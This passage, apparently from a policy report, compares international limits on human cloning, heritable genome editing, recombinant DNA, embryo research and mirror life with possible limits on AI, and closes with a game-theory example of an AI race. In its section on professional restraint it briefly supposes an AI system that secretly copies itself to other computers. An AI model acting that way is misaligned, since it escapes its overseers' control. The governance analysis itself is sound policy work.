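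Research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, starts with the same steps, but the embryo stays in the laboratory. Scientists take stem cells from the embryo, which destroys it, and hope to grow tissue that a patient's body will not reject. *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) explains that people who believe human life begins at fertilisation see research cloning as reproductive too.

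Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo and then using it to start a pregnancy, so the child can pass the change on. Scientists can also edit embryos purely for research, usually destroying them within 14 days. Ordinary gene therapy changes only a patient's body cells, so the patient's children do not inherit the change.

Both limits apply when someone transfers the embryo to a womb. That makes them easy to define, because a regulator need not judge how advanced a laboratory's work is. But a team can learn to edit embryos well through legal research, and then it needs only a willing fertility clinic to break the limit on gene editing.

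### Declarations and treaties

The first worldwide text was the *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997) from UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. Article 11 says that reproductive cloning is contrary to human dignity and that states should not permit it. Article 24 says only that heritable gene editing could be contrary to human dignity. UNESCO's members, including China, adopted the declaration unanimously. The United States had left the agency by then, but the UN General Assembly, where it has a vote, endorsed the declaration a year later.

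European countries have gone further with the Oviedo Convention, a binding agreement on medicine and human rights drawn up by the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation. Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if they do not aim to alter the genome of any descendants. A separate protocol bans creating a human being genetically identical to another. The table uses the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025), which runs to 14 November 2025.

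| | Oviedo Convention | Cloning protocol |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | December 1999 | March 2001 |
| Ratified | 31 countries | 24 countries |
| Signed but not ratified | 6, including Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden | 9, including France, Italy and the Netherlands |
| Never signed | Britain, Germany, Russia, the United States, Japan, China | The same countries |

All 31 parties to the convention belong to the Council of Europe, and none is a one-party state. The treaty therefore shows that democracies can bind one another, but it is not a precedent for an agreement with China. Article 13, which bans heritable changes, has been stable among the parties. Seven countries attached reservations or declarations to the convention, on matters such as tissue donation, but none concerned the ban. The Council of Europe also kept the ban in 2022 after a long review, according to *European Convention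 Continues to Ban Germline Editing* by the Center for Genetics and Society, a Californian advocacy group that opposes heritable editing.

Britain and Germany stayed out of the convention for opposite reasons. Britain found it too strict on embryo research, while critics in Germany found it too lax on research on patients who cannot consent. Both countries ban heritable editing under their own laws. Britain also made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001, but it cannot join the cloning protocol without signing the convention. The Netherlands signed the protocol with a declaration that "human being" means someone who has been born, which would leave research cloning legal under the protocol.

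### Why the UN treaty failed

In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly for a binding ban on reproductive cloning. No government defended reproductive cloning, but governments disagreed about research cloning. Shaun Pattinson and Timothy Caulfield describe the rival drafts in *Variations and voids* (2004). France and Germany wanted to leave research cloning for later, the United States and Spain wanted to ban both kinds at once, and Costa Rica proposed that every country make both a crime.

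Opponents of embryo research feared that a treaty against reproductive cloning alone would imply that research cloning was acceptable. Countries that wanted to do research cloning could not sign a ban on it. In November 2003 the UN General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the decision. A year later the committee gave up on a treaty and began work on a declaration.

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on Human Cloning on 8 March 2005, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 countries absent. It asks states to ban all forms of human cloning, but only "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". A government that wants to allow research cloning can say that such cloning is compatible with human dignity. South Africa's delegate said the wording was deliberately ambiguous for this reason.

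The United Nations published the full record of the vote. Here are some of the countries on each side, grouped by their political system in 2005.

| Vote | Competitive democracies | One-party and other authoritarian states |
|---|---|---|
| For (84) | United States, Germany, Italy, Australia, Poland | Saudi Arabia, Uzbekistan, Sudan, Eritrea |
| Against (34) | Britain, France, Japan, India, Canada | China, Cuba, North Korea, Laos, Belarus |
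| Abstained (37) | South Africa, Israel, Argentina, Uruguay | Iran, Syria, Egypt, Myanmar |

States did not vote along the lines of their political systems. The European Union split 14 against and 10 in favour, with Greece absent. The G7 group of rich democracies split four against and three in favour. All four communist states that voted were against, but so were most of Western Europe's large research powers. China and Britain gave nearly the same reason. Both opposed reproductive cloning, wanted to keep research cloning under strict control, and objected that the text could seem to ban both kinds.

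Views on embryo research explain the UN vote on a non-binding human cloning ban better than political systems do. Britain, China, India, South Korea and Singapore voted against the ban because they wanted to keep research cloning legal. Costa Rica, Uganda and Ethiopia voted for it because they objected to experiments on embryos. According to the Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*, many Islamic states abstained because they had no common view on whether such research destroys human life.

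Spain is the best evidence that political systems did not determine countries' positions on cloning. It had backed the American proposal for a complete ban, but after electing a Socialist government in 2004, it voted against the UN declaration on human cloning in 2005. Norway's vote did not reflect its own law, which banned both reproductive and therapeutic cloning. It voted no because the text lacked consensus.

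Governments all said they wanted a ban on reproductive cloning, but they lost it because some of them insisted on settling the harder issue of research cloning in the same treaty. A narrow limit on AI could fail the same way. The governments' agreement may also have been weaker than it looked, since none of them had to ratify anything. The United States demanded the strictest treaty but has never passed a federal law against reproductive cloning. The House of Representatives voted to ban all human cloning in 2001 and 2003, but both bills died in the Senate over research cloning.

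UNESCO tried again in 2008, when a working group of its bioethics committee recommended a treaty against reproductive cloning. The group withdrew the idea in 2009 and revived it in 2010. Langlois, who attended some of the meetings, reports that American delegates were puzzled to see the proposal back. Germany, which had asked for a treaty in 2001, now preferred the status quo. UNESCO dropped the matter in 2011. Its member states became more sympathetic to a ban in 2015, but no negotiations followed.

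### What national rules say

Without a treaty, the limits are mostly national rules. In *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020) looked for laws, regulations, guidelines, professional codes and treaties on embryo editing in 106 countries. They found relevant documents in 96 and sorted those countries by what the documents allowed.

| Policy | Editing to start a pregnancy | Editing in the laboratory only |
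|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 19 |
| Prohibited with exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Explicitly permitted | 0 | 11 |
| Unclear | 3 | 6 |
| No policy on this use | 18 | 56 |

China, Britain, India, Japan and the United States are among the 11 countries that permit gene editing in the laboratory, though American scientists cannot use federal money for it. These countries set the same limit despite having very different governments.

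In 2001, governments agreed at least as widely about reproductive cloning as they later did about heritable genome editing, but they still failed to write a treaty. Marcy Darnovsky, who co-wrote the survey, was therefore too hopeful when she concluded in the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries* that a global agreement could be within reach.

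The count also makes the limit look firmer than it is. It is based on the wording of the texts and treats a guideline without penalties the same as a criminal law. *Response to Levrier* (2021) explains that the count leaves out how courts or legislatures might change the rules. The 75 countries with a ban are well under half of the world's countries. Two of the count's four authors work for the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, but they published the passages behind each decision so others could check them.

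Overall, little has changed since then. Hunt (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, still puts the number of countries with a legal ban at 70. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (November 2026) reported that no country has a law explicitly permitting the practice.

### The He Jiankui case

In 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the father had HIV and the mother did not. He fertilised their eggs in a laboratory and used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to try to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV normally needs to infect cells. That November, just before an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong, he announced the birth of twin girls. A third edited child was born later.

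The children had little to gain from the editing. Clinics can already wash the sperm of a father with HIV to prevent him from infecting his child, and there is no proof that He Jiankui's edits made the girls resistant to the virus. The edits also exposed the girls to a risk of unintended changes elsewhere in their DNA.

Chinese rules already forbade He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) cites ethical guidelines that the science and health ministries issued in 2003. But the guidelines set no criminal penalty. Several agencies shared responsibility, and hospitals relied on ethics committees whose members often had no training for the work. Chinese investigators later said that He Jiankui had forged his ethical approval.

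Prosecutors therefore had to use a general law. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted him of practising medicine without a licence, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000 at the time. Two colleagues received shorter sentences.

China then closed the gap in its law. A new article in the Civil Code of May 2020 covers research on human genes and embryos. That December, China also amended its criminal law. The amendment, in force since March 2021, makes it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, with a maximum sentence of seven years. China now has an explicit national ban on reproductive cloning, which the United States still lacks.

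In July 2024, China issued a national ethics guideline that calls any clinical research on heritable editing "irresponsible and not allowed" at present. Researchers may propose such work only after they have resolved the safety problems and society broadly accepts it. Zou and colleagues think this guideline is friendlier to innovation than earlier Chinese policy. It is closer to a moratorium than a permanent ban, but the criminal law would still block such research until the legislature changed it.

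The case shows that a one-party state can punish a breach of an international norm and tighten its own rules within about two years. It is weaker evidence on whether the norm can prevent a breach. Nobody stopped He Jiankui, and several American scientists who had heard about his plans or the pregnancy did not speak out publicly. The world learned of the births largely because he wanted credit for them.

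Beijing also had very little to lose by punishing him. He had embarrassed the government, and his work had no military or economic importance. If a Chinese AI company broke an agreed limit while building something the state wanted, prosecutors would face a much harder choice.

### New pressure on the limit

The main scientific objection to heritable editing has weakened somewhat since 2018. The CRISPR method that He Jiankui used cuts both strands of the DNA, which can cause the loss of an entire chromosome in embryos. A newer method, base editing, changes a single letter of the DNA. In 2026 teams at Cambridge and Columbia used it on human embryos in the laboratory and found a lower risk of large errors. Amander Clark of the University of California, Los Angeles, who was not involved, told Hunt that six years ago she had considered editing human embryos "a non-starter". She now thinks it might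 one day treat disease.

Editing embryos is still far from safe. Both teams found unintended edits, and in some embryos the intended edit reached only some of the cells. A clinic would struggle to detect partial editing because it can test only a few cells without destroying the embryo. If unedited cells later formed the liver, an edit meant to prevent liver disease might fail.

Several American companies are nevertheless working towards gene-edited babies. Origin Genomics, in New York, tests its editing tools on stem cells from embryos donated by families with inherited diseases. Its chief executive, Cathy Tie, hopes to collect enough safety data to change American law, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). An earlier company she co-founded, Manhattan Genomics, shut down in March 2026. Preventive, in San Francisco, has raised $30 million from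 investors including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Its founder says the company will publish its results before considering any trial in people.

The US Congress forbids the Food and Drug Administration to spend money on even considering an application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and a trial without the agency's approval would be illegal. But this ban is part of the agency's annual funding law and lapses unless Congress renews it, so the American limit is formally weaker than the Chinese one.

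Companies could also go abroad. Preventive has considered working in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to press reports cited in Bibaleze's *Otroci po naročilu*, a Slovenian article. The UAE is one of the five countries in the 2020 survey whose bans allow exceptions. Alta Charo, a professor emerita of law and bioethics, told NPR that "genome-editing tourism" is her main fear.

Something similar has already happened with three-person IVF, in which doctors combine the parents' DNA with a donor's egg so that the child does not inherit certain diseases from the mother. The United States does not allow it, but clinics in countries without rules now routinely offer it to foreign patients, according to an investigation by the news site STAT that the Center for Genetics and Society summarised in November 2026. National bans cannot prevent this unless every country with capable clinics has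 one or governments punish citizens who go abroad for the procedure.

Three organisations in the gene therapy business want governments to halt heritable gene editing worldwide for 10 years. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) announced their joint appeal in May 2025. The International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, which co-signed, cites the lack of evidence that such editing is safe, the small number of patients who would need it, and the absence of a global ethical consensus (ISCT, 2025). The organisations repeated the call that November in response to the new companies, and asked for "enforceable global governance". They have their own interest in a moratorium, since another scandal over edited babies could damage public trust in their treatments. No government has turned the appeal into a binding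 agreement.

South Africa came closest to loosening its rules. National research guidelines issued in 2024 included a section on heritable editing that was more encouraging in tone than other countries' policies. After scientists, lawyers and patient groups objected, the national ethics council withdrew the section in 2025. Experts at a public meeting in Pretoria in October 2026 reached no decision. One expert, the lawyer Donrich Thaldar, argued that the constitution's protection of reproductive choice should cover editing, which would require the government to justify any restriction. If a South African court accepted that argument, it could remove the limit without a vote in parliament.

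Armenia, by contrast, ratified the Oviedo Convention in October 2025. The World Health Organization published a framework for governing human genome editing in 2021 and planned to review the results within three years, but it had published no assessment by the end of 2025, according to *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*.

### What has kept the limits in place

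National laws are part of the reason these limits have held. They keep large hospitals and universities away from the work, and since 2021 a Chinese scientist who repeated He's experiment would risk seven years in prison. But the survey found 18 countries with policies on genome editing but none on its use to start a pregnancy, and another 10 with no relevant policy. No wave of cloned or edited babies has come from these countries, so something besides the law must have held people back.

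Professional norms restrain scientists even where no law applies. A scientist who created an edited baby would probably lose grants, colleagues and the chance to publish in good journals. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said publicly that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent deafness. He sought approval through official channels and did not get it. The norm did not stop He Jiankui because he expected to be admired.

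Norms can also shift. When Huang Junjiu of Sun Yat-sen University edited human embryos in the laboratory in 2015, most Western scientists disapproved, even though his embryos could not have developed into babies. Within five years, scientists had published more than ten papers on such work. The International Society for Stem Cell Research has since moved heritable editing from its list of prohibited research to a category called "currently not permitted".

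Weak demand has probably mattered more. Couples who might pass on a serious disease can usually have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. If each parent carries one faulty copy of the cystic fibrosis gene, each embryo has a one in four chance of the disease, and the chance that five embryos are all affected is about one in a thousand. For a disease that can be inherited from one affected parent, such as Huntington's, each embryo usually has a one in two chance, and five embryos would all be affected about 3% of the time. Only a few couples, such as those who both have cystic fibrosis, can never produce a healthy embryo.

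NPR describes Nicole Ezra, who inherited a condition that causes bowel cancer. Several rounds of IVF gave her and her husband one healthy embryo, but she lost the pregnancy. The couple then invested in Origin and donated three affected embryos to its research. Too few families are in this position to create a large market for gene editing. Cloning has even fewer potential customers, since other fertility treatments can help most people who want a child.

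Demand could be much stronger for smarter or healthier babies. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, California, where about 100 people discussed engineering smarter and stronger children. Nobody currently knows how to do this, because such traits depend on many genes and on upbringing.

Safety doubts reinforce all the other restraints. They let governments that disagree about embryos refuse without having to defend a religious or moral position. They also make the agreement temporary. Marchant (2021), in *Global Governance of Human Genome Editing*, finds that all countries agree heritable editing should not go ahead now, but expects them to diverge if researchers show that it is safe and effective. Cloning has not been shown to be safe and effective either. Chinese scientists who cloned monkeys in 2018 transferred 79 embryos made from fetal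 cells and got two healthy babies.

### How far AI differs

Limiting human cloning and gene editing does not make a country more vulnerable to its rivals. If China allowed gene-edited babies tomorrow, the United States would be no less secure, and the children could not serve in an army for about 20 years. Each government can therefore keep its own limit without checking whether others keep theirs. With AI, the US and Chinese governments each fear that slowing down alone would help the other.

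Preventive's $30 million is also tiny beside China's $175 billion AI industry. No large company depends on making edited babies, so no powerful lobby opposes the ban. An AI ceiling, however, would restrict the main product of some of the world's most valuable companies.

The biological limits also allow most of the technology's benefits. Doctors can use gene therapy on patients, and scientists can edit embryos in the laboratory as long as nobody uses one to start a pregnancy. The dangerous part of general-purpose AI is harder to separate, because the training that makes a model better at medicine or programming may also make it better at cyberattacks or at building its successor.

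Breaching a limit on superintelligence would have very different consequences from breaching one on gene editing. He Jiankui's experiment put three children at risk, and governments had time to respond with better laws. Anyone who shares MIRI's fear of a single superintelligence would need a limit that works much better than the one on gene editing.

The closest match in AI is a narrow rule against something neither government wants, such as letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. Gao Wen's restriction on systems that rewrite their own goals might also qualify if companies saw little profit in such systems. A ban on recursive self-improvement would be much harder to maintain, because the leading companies expect self-improvement to make them more competitive.

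## Limits on genetic engineering that began with scientists

Biologists have sometimes restrained their own work before governments told them to. In 1974 they stopped some gene-splicing experiments until they could agree on safety rules. Embryo researchers have kept to a 14-day limit on growing human embryos, even in countries where no law requires it. Since 2024 scientists have been trying to prevent anyone from creating mirror life, organisms made of mirror-image molecules. These efforts brought in scientists from the Soviet Union or China as well as the West. But researchers had to give up little, and the gene-splicing rules did not stop the Soviet government from building biological weapons.

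### The pause of 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His group also considered putting the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York, called him to object that this might spread cancer genes to people. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed that part of the work, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, from 1975 to 1981.

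By 1973 a newly discovered enzyme had made it much easier to join DNA. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the dangers, and the academy put Berg in charge of a committee. In July 1974 the committee asked scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

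The committee had no power to enforce this moratorium, but no one appears to have broken it. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama told colleagues around the world that he was stopping experiments he had already begun. France's state research agency imposed a similar pause when it reviewed grants.

### What Asilomar settled and what it left out

The pause lasted just over seven months, until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 journalists. Five scientists came from the Soviet Union and one from Poland. Nobody came from China, where the Cultural Revolution had badly damaged science.

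On the last morning the scientists voted by a show of hands to resume most of the work under safety rules. Only four or five opposed the final statement, including James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who had signed the call for a pause but now wanted work to resume without such detailed restrictions. A. A. Bayev, speaking for the Soviet group, supported the agreement and said that the scientific community could be united even in a politically divided world.

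The Soviet government had recently begun a secret germ weapons programme, and members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it, according to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025). *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how new biotechnology, including recombinant DNA, drove the programme. The Soviet Union had already signed the treaty banning such weapons. David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, later said that they had believed "somewhat naively" that everyone was keeping to the treaty, as quoted in *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen’s Biological War* (Jacobsen, 2026).

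The conference's organisers had left weapons off the agenda, so the Soviet delegates could sincerely support its safety rules, which protected weapons scientists too. Nobody could infer the Soviet government's plans from this support, which reflected only what Soviet biologists thought about accidents.

The conference also avoided the question of money. A few weeks earlier, Berg had been horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly applied for a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had come out in time, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich.

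The public had little say either. A group called Science for the People sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone, but the conference did not formally discuss it. Many of the original leaders returned to Asilomar 25 years later to discuss whether scientists could still reach such an outcome, and whether they should want to. A participant wrote in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that the consensus was that the 1975 meeting had succeeded only because the organisers limited discussion to safety. The UN negotiations on cloning failed partly because governments did not narrow the question in this way.

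### Rules that matched the danger

The scientists agreed that the more dangerous an experiment seemed, the stricter its precautions should be. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of precautions, each adding to those of the level below.

| Level of risk | Main precautions | Example of an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
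| Low | No sucking liquids into tubes by mouth; access for staff only | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes |
| Moderate | Gloves; air pressure that keeps germs in; microbes that grow poorly outside the laboratory | Putting DNA from mammals into bacteria |
| High | Airlocks; showers on leaving; treatment of air and waste | Making a very dangerous germ resistant to more antibiotics |

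The scientists also put off a few experiments that they thought no existing laboratory could contain. These were copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying genes for toxins, and growing more than 10 litres of an engineered culture that could make harmful products.

In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson recalls that the voluntary Asilomar agreements were losing their influence over scientists by 1976, about a year after they were made, while critics in several towns threatened to get the research banned locally. NIH issued official guidelines that June. According to Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982), they at first bound only scientists funded by NIH, but other federal agencies soon adopted them and most companies chose to follow them. Congress considered a dozen bills on the subject in 1977 and 1978 and passed none.

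NIH paid for the vast majority of American recombinant DNA research, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, and it could withhold grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, treated patients in Israel and Italy with recombinant DNA without the approvals that NIH required. American law had not stopped him from working abroad, but he still depended on American grants. He lost some of them and resigned as head of his department.

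The rules became looser as evidence accumulated. Experts on infection judged it very unlikely that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of the experiments, could cause an epidemic. NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978 and exempted most work with K-12 in 1981. But in February 1982 its advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep the remaining rules compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. That June, while the Soviet germ weapons programme was still running, the committee declined to add a ban on using the technique for such weapons because it thought the existing treaty already covered this.

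Genetic engineering never had a single set of international rules. Britain and the United States wrote different rules at about the same time, and Fredrickson took a draft of the revised American rules to Beijing in 1978. He recognized that an agreement among scientists had limits, because they remain citizens of countries whose laws can override it.

### The 14-day limit on human embryos

The first IVF baby was born in Britain in 1978, which raised the question of how long researchers should be allowed to keep embryos alive outside the body. An American ethics board proposed a limit of 14 days in 1979. A British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990.

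About 14 days after fertilisation, a line of cells called the primitive streak forms, marking where the body's main axis will be. An embryo rarely splits into twins after this, so some people see this stage as the start of an individual. Others think an individual begins at fertilisation, or much later. Warnock's committee did not have to settle this argument, because a regulator can enforce a 14-day limit whichever view is right.

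The 14-day limit on human embryo research spread to countries with very different politics. Of 22 countries that do a lot of research, 17 allowed research on human embryos and 12 of those had the limit, according to a survey cited by the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute. China added the limit to its regulations in 2003, according to The Star's *Chinese scientists join global debate on human embryo research restrictions* (2024). Canada, South Korea and South Africa made it law.

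No US federal law imposes the limit, but American scientists have kept to it. Scientific American reports that university review committees and private funders often rely on the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), the field's main professional body. A scientist who ignored the guidelines would therefore have trouble getting approval or money for work that might be legal.

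For three decades the limit hardly affected research, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for that long. In 2016 teams in Britain and the United States grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and then stopped. Some Chinese laboratories have also come close to the limit, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists join global debate on human embryo research restrictions*. More time could now help scientists learn, for example, why many pregnancies fail in the third and fourth weeks.

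The ISSCR dropped its own ban in 2021. Its new guidelines set no new maximum, and they allow a special review to approve growing embryos for longer if a country has "broad public support" for it and local rules permit it. British law stayed the same, according to Progress Educational Trust's *New embryo and stem cell research guidelines*. The Dutch government's health advisers recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and Britain's fertility regulator backed it a year later, but neither recommendation could change the law by itself.

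Chinese scientists are also asking for a longer limit. In *An exploratory proposal for a revision to the 14-day rule*, Tan, Lu and colleagues (2025) suggest a cautious extension under strict oversight if China decides to change its regulations. In *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule*, Xue and Shang warn that the ISSCR's decision has created new problems for every country's laws. If one country moved to 28 days, scientists elsewhere could fairly complain that they were falling behind.

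The history of this limit suggests that a ceiling on AI would be easy to accept if it were set well above what companies can currently build, but that they would press to raise it as they got close. The ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty is far below what companies already train, so they would press to raise it from the first day.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses and other microbes that normally limit bacterial populations might be unable to attack it.

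In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that mirror bacteria could cause a global disaster and that nobody should create them. The scientists worked in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China, India and Japan. Two had won Nobel prizes, according to The Milo Way's blog post *Nuclear Before Trinity* (2026). Several had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. The scientists do not believe anyone is now trying to build mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

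Scientists can give up mirror bacteria without losing much. Mirror-image molecules might make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can produce them without mirror bacteria.

Meetings on mirror life followed quickly in 2025. In February, about 300 people, including some from China, met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology, and some participants drew up a public appeal about mirror life. More than 150 experts met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that June. Researchers also discussed the subject in Manchester and at the US National Academies, and diplomats took it up in Geneva in 2026, as GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports.

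Funders have also begun to act. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a large American charity, refuses to pay for the creation of mirror organisms, according to Particle News' *Scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning*. In 2019, before the warning, the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million for two related projects.

Official bodies have mostly given advice. The Milo Way reports that Britain, Germany and UNESCO have recommended precautionary moratoriums, but these recommendations do not bind laboratories. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes an international code of conduct, with promises from scientists and funders, as a step towards government rules. John Glass, a synthetic biologist and one of the 38 authors, wants laws now.

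The hardest decision will be how early to stop work that could lead to mirror bacteria. A ban on making a complete mirror bacterium would be a clear limit, but researchers would first have to build parts such as a mirror version of the ribosome, which makes a cell's proteins. A mirror ribosome could be very useful for producing drugs. One of the leading laboratories in mirror-image biology is in Hangzhou, China, so a limit on such parts would soon test whether American and Chinese scientists still agree when the limit restricts useful research.

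### A treaty that governments wrote

By contrast, governments negotiated the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety as a binding agreement. They adopted it in 2000, when modified crops were already a large business. It covers trade in living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seeds. Before the first shipment of seed for planting, the exporter must notify the importing country, which can assess the risks and refuse the shipment. The rules are lighter for grain used as food or animal feed.

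More than 170 states have joined the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, including most of Europe, and China joined in 2005. The United States cannot join because it never ratified the parent treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity. Canada, Australia and Argentina also stayed out. All four countries export large amounts of grain and had resisted strict rules in the negotiations, so trade explains the split better than political systems do.

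Membership in the protocol is only modest evidence that China would accept a limit on AI. The protocol lets each country develop whatever crops it likes at home and strengthens its right to refuse other countries' products. That suited China, which buys huge amounts of American grain and soybeans. In 2013 and 2014 it used its own import rules to reject more than a million tonnes of American maize containing a strain it had not approved.

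American laboratories adopted the 14-day limit without a Senate vote. Professional rules can spread to countries that would never ratify a treaty, but governments can ignore them.

### Whether AI companies could do the same

AI researchers have tried to copy Asilomar. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, but no leading company paused. Most of the signers were asking other people to stop, whereas Berg and his colleagues had mostly asked for restraint in their own field, and several of them did the experiments in question.

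The petition of July 2026 looks more like Berg's letter, because its signatories build frontier AI. The field is also small enough for such an appeal to reach most of the people who matter, if MIRI is right that the top companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But an engineer at an AI company has less control over research than a biology professor who could decide what his own laboratory worked on. If the engineer refuses a task or resigns, the company can give the work to someone else.

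Biologists also had a strong reason to be open. They earned their reputations by publishing, so an experiment they had to hide was of little use to them. An AI company, however, can make money from a model without explaining how it was trained, or use the model privately to improve the next one, so other companies might not find out that it had broken an agreement.

AI companies also have no common funder like NIH, and their investors expect them to compete. The nearest equivalent is the supply of advanced chips, but governments control access to those, and the United States already uses that control against China.

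A clear limit is easier to find for embryo research than for AI. Human embryos reach the same stage of development at about 14 days however good the laboratory is, so a 14-day limit on growing them continues to mark that stage as techniques improve. A limit on computing power for AI is just as easy to state, but it becomes outdated as companies learn to build more capable systems with less computing power.

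The largest difference between recombinant DNA and AI is how much developers lose by waiting. Biologists paused for seven months when no company sold a product made with recombinant DNA. Cobb argues that people need to debate a technology before it is on the market, and that it is already too late to do much to restrict AI. That is too pessimistic about small steps, since Anthropic has accepted a six-week delay to its next training run. But a company can end a self-imposed delay whenever it likes, which makes it far less demanding than a common limit.

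Professional restraint could still work for dangerous kinds of AI that nobody yet sells or depends on. A plausible example is an AI system that secretly copies itself to other computers, because no honest company has customers for one. Chinese and Western scientists attempted this kind of restraint when they endorsed red lines in Beijing in 2024.

Even a sincere promise by Chinese and American researchers would not bind their governments. Some of the Soviet biologists who approved the safety rules at Asilomar were also helping with a secret weapons programme. A Chinese or American scientist today might not know what the military is building, or might be forbidden to say. Scientists can help their governments agree on what is dangerous, but each government would need its own evidence that the other had no secret project.

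## When do rivals gain from a shared limit?

Two rivals both gain from a limit if each would rather both hold back than both race. Whether the limit lasts depends largely on how much either could gain by breaking it. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union, despite their opposed political systems, kept several limits on weapons that neither expected to win with. A lead in AI might be worth far more than a lead in those weapons. If the American and Chinese governments both believed that, they would find a limit very hard to keep, but neither government acts as if it fully believes this.

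### A worked example

Suppose two equally strong countries each choose whether to hold back or race towards more powerful AI. Racing might cause a disaster, which would take 100 points from each country. The chance is 10% if one country races and 12% if both do. A country gets a lead only if it races alone, and the lead adds points to its score and takes the same number from its rival's.

If a lead is worth 4 points, a country that races alone expects to gain 4 and lose 10 (10% of 100), for a score of −6. The table shows one country's score when the prize is 4 points and when it is 30, which represents lasting dominance.

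| What the countries do | Lead worth 4 | Lead worth 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | −6 | +20 |
| It holds back alone | −14 | −40 |
| Both race | −12 | −12 |

With the small prize, each country does best by copying the other. If its rival holds back, a country scores 0 by holding back and −6 by racing. If its rival races, it scores −12 by racing and −14 by holding back. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or a stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau that appears in Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Hunters who work together will catch a stag and eat well, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will chase a hare instead.

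With the large prize, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, racing yields 20 instead of 0, and if the rival races, it yields −12 instead of −40. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get −12, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if neither raced. The only change from the previous case is in how large the countries believe the prize to be, and the danger is the same.

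In this example, the switch happens when a lead is worth 10 points, which equals the expected loss from racing alone. Below that, the countries need more trust as the value of a lead grows. If a lead is worth 4 points, a country should hold back as long as it sees at least a 25% chance that its rival will too. At 8 points it needs to see at least a 75% chance, and at 10 it needs to be certain.

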